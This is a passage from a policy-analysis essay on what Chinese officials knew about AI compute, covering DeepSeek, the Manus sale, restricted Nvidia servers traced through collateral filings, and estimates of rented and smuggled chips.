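Electricity meters in China would not record the power used by the 15,000 chips in Malaysia. If the parent company paid for the chips from China at 80,000 yuan per chip per year, banks would record transfers of 1.2 billion yuan a year, because China controls payments in foreign currency. The foreign-exchange regulator could see those records, perhaps under the heading "cloud services". If the Singapore subsidiary paid from its own foreign income, banks in China would have no transfer to record.

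The finished model might not reveal that the company trained it abroad either. Under the same assumptions as before, 15,000 chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The 20,000 declared chips could have performed 6.2 × 10^25 in that time, so a CAC official who estimated the model's compute would conclude that the company could have trained it at home. Training abroad is already common, according to Caijing, so this problem is realistic.

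New export rules might reveal the Malaysian site. In October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model online, but Beijing wants more oversight when companies deploy the underlying technology on overseas servers. If the final rules required the invented company to apply before moving its model to Malaysia, officials would at least learn that the site existed. The application would probably go to the commerce ministry, which administers China's technology-export rules, and MIIT would have to ask for a copy.

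## Four cases of what officials knew, and when

The invented company is easy to judge because its true number of chips is given. In real cases, outsiders have to infer both what was true and what officials believed, mostly from what officials did next. They can do this, at least roughly, for DeepSeek's rise, the sale of the agent company Manus, a batch of restricted Nvidia servers, and the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad or smuggle in. In all four cases, officials may have known more than they showed and decided to do nothing.

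### DeepSeek before R1

DeepSeek made a good deal of information about itself public before most of the world noticed it. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said publicly that the company's problem had never been money but American bans on advanced chips, according to Time. On 20 November DeepSeek released a public preview of R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. On 26 December it released V3, the general model on which it built the finished R1.

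V3 came with a technical report that described the training run. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.79 million chip-hours, which works out at 57 days. The model had 37 billion parameters active at each step and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training then gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twentieth of the 90-day run described at the start. Any official who read the report could have calculated this in December, without help from a Party branch or a shareholder. But the figures covered only the final run. They didn't include earlier experiments or the total number of chips that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had.

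DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. That day, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people to comment on the government's draft annual report. Nvidia's shares did not crash until a week later. Somebody must have invited Liang before R1 came out, so at least one office in the central government already thought DeepSeek was worth hearing from.

The invitation complicates the Carnegie Endowment's judgement that the release seemingly surprised China's leaders. Carnegie notes that they afterwards invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster and promised better AI laws. The invitation is compatible with surprise if the premier's staff knew of a promising laboratory in Hangzhou but did not expect it to come so close to the best American models. In that case the leaders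 had the facts but did not understand their significance, which is a failure at the third of the five steps.

Few of the informal channels could have helped. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026, so no state shareholder was reading its accounts. It was large enough to have a Party branch, but there is no public record of what such a branch might have reported or what Hangzhou's officials had seen. The CAC probably knew the product best, because DeepSeek already offered a public chatbot and would have had to file it and hand over test accounts. But the CAC's reviewers were mainly looking for forbidden answers, so a model that was unusually good at mathematics would have passed in the same way as a mediocre one.

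Later travel precautions make it less likely that leaders understood how good R1 was and chose to leave DeepSeek alone, though they had little reason to interfere with a company that was advancing industrial policy with its own money. In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek employees, who could not travel abroad freely. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. These precautions would have been more effective in November, when a researcher could still have left unnoticed, so leaders who understood R1 would probably have taken them then.

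The timing has another possible explanation. Foreign recruiters also learned in January who DeepSeek's researchers were, so the risk of losing them rose suddenly, even if officials had valued them all along. The central government probably knew of DeepSeek but underestimated it. That fits the evidence better than complete ignorance or full knowledge, but nobody has published a document from before January that would settle the matter.

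Carnegie also describes an earlier gap in what officials knew, this one more about counting chips. When Washington restricted exports in October 2022, the controls looked like a major, perhaps existential, threat to Chinese AI. Their effect turned out to be modest, partly because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and partly because Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Carnegie writes that no one knew this in late 2022. Officials could not have foreseen Nvidia's new chips, but each company presumably knew the size of its own stockpile. If officials had collected those numbers from the ten or so largest buyers, they would have had less cause for alarm.

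### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market and writing up the results. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025, and officials noticed at once. Within weeks, state television had covered Manus, and Beijing's city government had announced that an earlier assistant from the same company had completed its generative AI filing.

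In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed much of its staff in China. Newspapers reported the move, so officials did not need an informal channel to learn of it, and they took no public action.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 29 December that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China after calling them to a meeting in Beijing. On 27 April the NDRC's office for foreign-investment security reviews banned the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

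The first known step therefore came ten days after the announcement, and the ban came almost four months after it. One of Manus's early investors said the negotiations had taken little more than ten days. A report from a Party branch could hardly have reached Beijing in that time, and by then most of the people who knew about the talks worked in Singapore. Manus's Chinese backers, including Tencent, were better placed to tell officials. If any of them did, officials did not visibly act on the warning before the announcement.

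Officials most likely learned of the sale when Meta announced it, or a few days earlier. In its first statement, the ministry promised only to assess the deal, which suggests that it had just started looking into it. An official who had learned of the talks in mid-December could have stopped them by calling the founders. There was good reason to act early, because once a deal closes, the buyer's engineers can study the software and get to know the team, and an order to return the shares does not reverse that. Officials may still have heard about the sale in December and waited, since a public ban frightens other founders more than a private telephone call does, and the government may have wanted an example.

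Manus built its agent mostly on other companies' models, so it had no large training run to hide, and the case offers little evidence about compute. It does show that the state can have far more influence over a company than knowledge of it. Officials seem to have been unaware of a $2 billion sale while the founders were negotiating it, but they later ordered its reversal even though the company was already based abroad.

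### Servers pledged for loans

Computing hardware leaves more records than negotiations do, and in late 2026 reporters found some of them in Chinese government files. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation published on 2 December. Nearly 400 servers had gone to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui connected to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, and to Huang's family. Most of the servers contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had newer Nvidia Blackwell chips. Of these, the US allows only the H200 into China, and it has done so only since December 2025, after many of the filings were made.

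Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 400 servers would hold about 3,200. The chips would draw just under 5 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. At the speeds assumed earlier, they could perform about 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times as many as DeepSeek needed to train V3.

The reporters went through hundreds of pages that companies had submitted to China's central bank about servers pledged as collateral for loans. The companies described the machines as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" and gave their serial numbers, but did not name Nvidia. The reporters looked up those numbers on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, and found which processors were inside. Super Micro said it did no business with the companies concerned, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter.

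Bloomberg had used Chinese government filings in the same way some weeks earlier. It reported that Aperia, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and that the filings later linked those servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing (summarised in EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm*, 2026). Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng had obtained them.

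The filings appear to be entries in the central bank's register of movable collateral. A lender enters its claim there so that the borrower can't pledge the same machine twice. Under the bank's rules, anyone who opens an account can search the register by the borrower's name, and the bank does not check whether an entry is true. An official at MIIT could therefore have read these entries as easily as a journalist, a customs officer or a competitor could.

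But officials can search by borrower only if they already have the name. An official who wanted to know how many H100s were in Anhui could not search the register for that. The official would have had to suspect a particular data-centre company in Wuhu, pull its filings and match the serial numbers one at a time. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an even less obvious trail. According to Chinese financing filings, the start-up Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, an official who searched the register for companies known to work in AI would probably have missed the servers.

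That makes it plausible that nobody in Beijing had connected the facts. But the rival explanation, that officials had no wish to act, is stronger here than for DeepSeek or Manus. The bans on exporting these chips are American, and a Chinese company that declares an H100 server at customs and pays the tax on it may not have broken any Chinese law. The borrowers also let lenders put serial numbers into a searchable state register, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared Chinese inspectors. This suggests that some owners of restricted chips hide them from Washington but make little effort to hide them from Beijing.

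Trade figures support this reading. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers, at $40,000 per chip, it would represent about 80,000 chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is suggestive but doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled. Because China recorded the larger figure, importers apparently declared the servers to Chinese customs, and any deception took place on the Malaysian side.

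Some restricted chips went to state institutions. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that MIIT would ask for technical advice, as a buyer. It awarded a contract that included four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The purchase was small, and the supplier may have been selling stock from before the October 2022 ban. Even so, people who work under the ministry handled a contract that listed a restricted chip.

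The security services may have known more than MIIT. American intelligence officials have concluded that Alice Huang gave information to China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Straits Times article. Reporters could not reach Huang, whose whereabouts are unknown. If the Americans are right, the security services had a contact with close knowledge of how Nvidia's chips moved through South-East Asia. That contact would have been an informal channel, very different from a Party branch or a board seat. The article does not describe what the information was about. An intelligence service that learned about servers would also have its own reasons not to tell MIIT.

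### The 24% and the 22%

Four hundred servers are a tiny part of the whole. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published an estimate in October 2026 of all the compute available to Chinese AI companies. Jeong (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, gives its main results. About 24% comes from Nvidia chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, and about 22% from smuggled chips. The total should reach the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of 2026. Multiplying out gives rough quantities:

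| Source of compute | Share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of overseas data centres | 24% | about 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 22% | about 1.0 million |
| Chinese-made chips and legal imports | 54% | about 2.5 million |

According to ServerNews, the institute adds up four sources of compute: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips, and foreign cloud capacity. Evidence on the two that matter here is thin. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the rented amount unknown and estimates it from the share of American cloud capacity that Chinese customers might be using. King finds that even a modest share could add more than 60% to China's own compute. The institute's 24% corresponds to an addition of about 32% (24 ÷ 76), roughly half as much.

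Estimates of smuggling vary even more. Epoch AI's simulation, which allowed for uncertainty about each input, gave a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute at the time would have been smuggled. Epoch AI was particularly unsure how much smuggling had escaped detection and how many of the chips reported missing had reached China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million for China's total compute.

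The institute's shares would change a lot if its inputs were wrong. If the true number of smuggled chips were half as large and everything else in the table were right, the smuggled share would fall from 22% to about 12%. If the number were twice as large, the share would rise to 36%. The remote share would also change, even though the number of rented chips would stay the same.

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is even to put chips in the right category. According to Grunewald, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 could have been in another warehouse in South-East Asia, available for rent, or they could have been in China. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

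Officials in Beijing certainly knew that companies were renting servers abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (November 2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, publicly accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model. According to Caijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day, crediting China's AI to self-reliance and international cooperation and objecting to politicising trade. He neither confirmed nor denied that the servers existed.

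Some of the customers are close to the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. It also describes a December 2025 deal in which Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Much of the new capacity in South-East Asia goes to Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Rentals on that scale are too large for a ministry to overlook.

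Knowing that companies rent chips abroad doesn't reveal how much each one rents, and none of this shows that any Chinese agency had a total. The publicly reported meetings about Nvidia's H20 and H200 dealt with chips for use in China. The American government had no total either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely only in late July 2026, a few days after Kratsios's accusation. Washington had authority over Nvidia and could ask it who had bought the servers. Beijing had no such power over Nvidia's sales in Malaysia, but it could ask the Chinese tenants.

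Washington may soon have much better information about the computing power Chinese companies rent overseas. Under rules Jeong describes, an overseas data centre must obtain an American licence before renting a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get one or stop. Tencent's Japanese contract is far above that limit. If suppliers apply, the American government will receive a list of Chinese customers and how much compute each uses, information the Chinese government does not appear to have.

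Officials very likely knew about chip rentals and let them continue. Renting was legal and gave Chinese laboratories chips that domestic manufacturers couldn't supply. Officials could approve of it without counting the chips, and a count might have been awkward because it would have shown how much national champions depended on American hardware.

To prepare for the loss of overseas compute, officials would have needed to know how much of each company's compute was rented. They could then have predicted which companies would suffer most. By the end of November 2026, Jeong reports, Zhipu was having trouble developing a model it had planned to release that month. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas capacity. Officials who lacked the rental figures can now work some of them out from the delays.

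How much officials knew about smuggling is harder to judge. Chinese customs recorded billions of dollars' worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, and the central bank's register held serial numbers, but an official would have to combine both with the manufacturers' data to reach a figure close to 22%. The Institute for Progress made its estimate from outside China. A Chinese ministry with access to customs declarations, tax invoices and electricity meters could almost certainly produce a better one if its leaders asked for it, but it is not known whether they have.

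### What the cases can support

Officials did worst when they needed to know what people were planning or what a result would mean. They apparently did not expect R1 to succeed as it did, and they moved against the sale of Manus only after Meta had announced it. Parts of the state did hold records of hardware (servers in Wuhu and imports from Malaysia), often because a lender or a tax office had money at stake. But those records stayed with whichever office had collected them, and they did not mention chips.

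Officials' failure to act is also weak evidence that they didn't know. They had good reasons to tolerate rented and smuggled compute, so they might have stayed silent about it whether or not they knew how much there was. Their delay over Manus is better evidence of ignorance, because they plainly disliked the sale and would have gained by acting sooner. The evidence from DeepSeek is stronger than that from compute but weaker than that from Manus.

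There is no sign in any of the four cases that a Party branch, a golden share or a state-appointed director supplied the information. DeepSeek had no state shareholder at the time, and neither Manus nor the data-centre companies are known to have had a state director. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what officials learn through board seats at the platform companies. All of these firms may have had Party branches, but a branch's reports would not normally become public.

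Journalists write about surprises, so the cases that become public also make officials look less informed than they may be. Suppose officials hear of 70 out of every 100 important developments in time and deal with them quietly, and the press reports 5% of those but half of the 30 that officials miss. Newspapers would then report 3.5 successes and 15 failures, and a reader would conclude that officials miss four developments out of five when they miss three in ten. If officials quietly stopped another founder from selling a company abroad in 2025, outsiders would not know to include that case alongside Manus.

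The cases are also not fully independent. The servers linked to Alice Huang's family may well be among the smuggled chips in the institute's 22%, and Megaspeed appears in both cases. Most of the evidence on chips comes from Americans who wanted to know whether export controls were working. They found servers in Chinese files but were not trying to find out which Chinese officials had opened those files. If the central bank keeps a history of searches of the register, it might show which officials looked up the servers in Wuhu.
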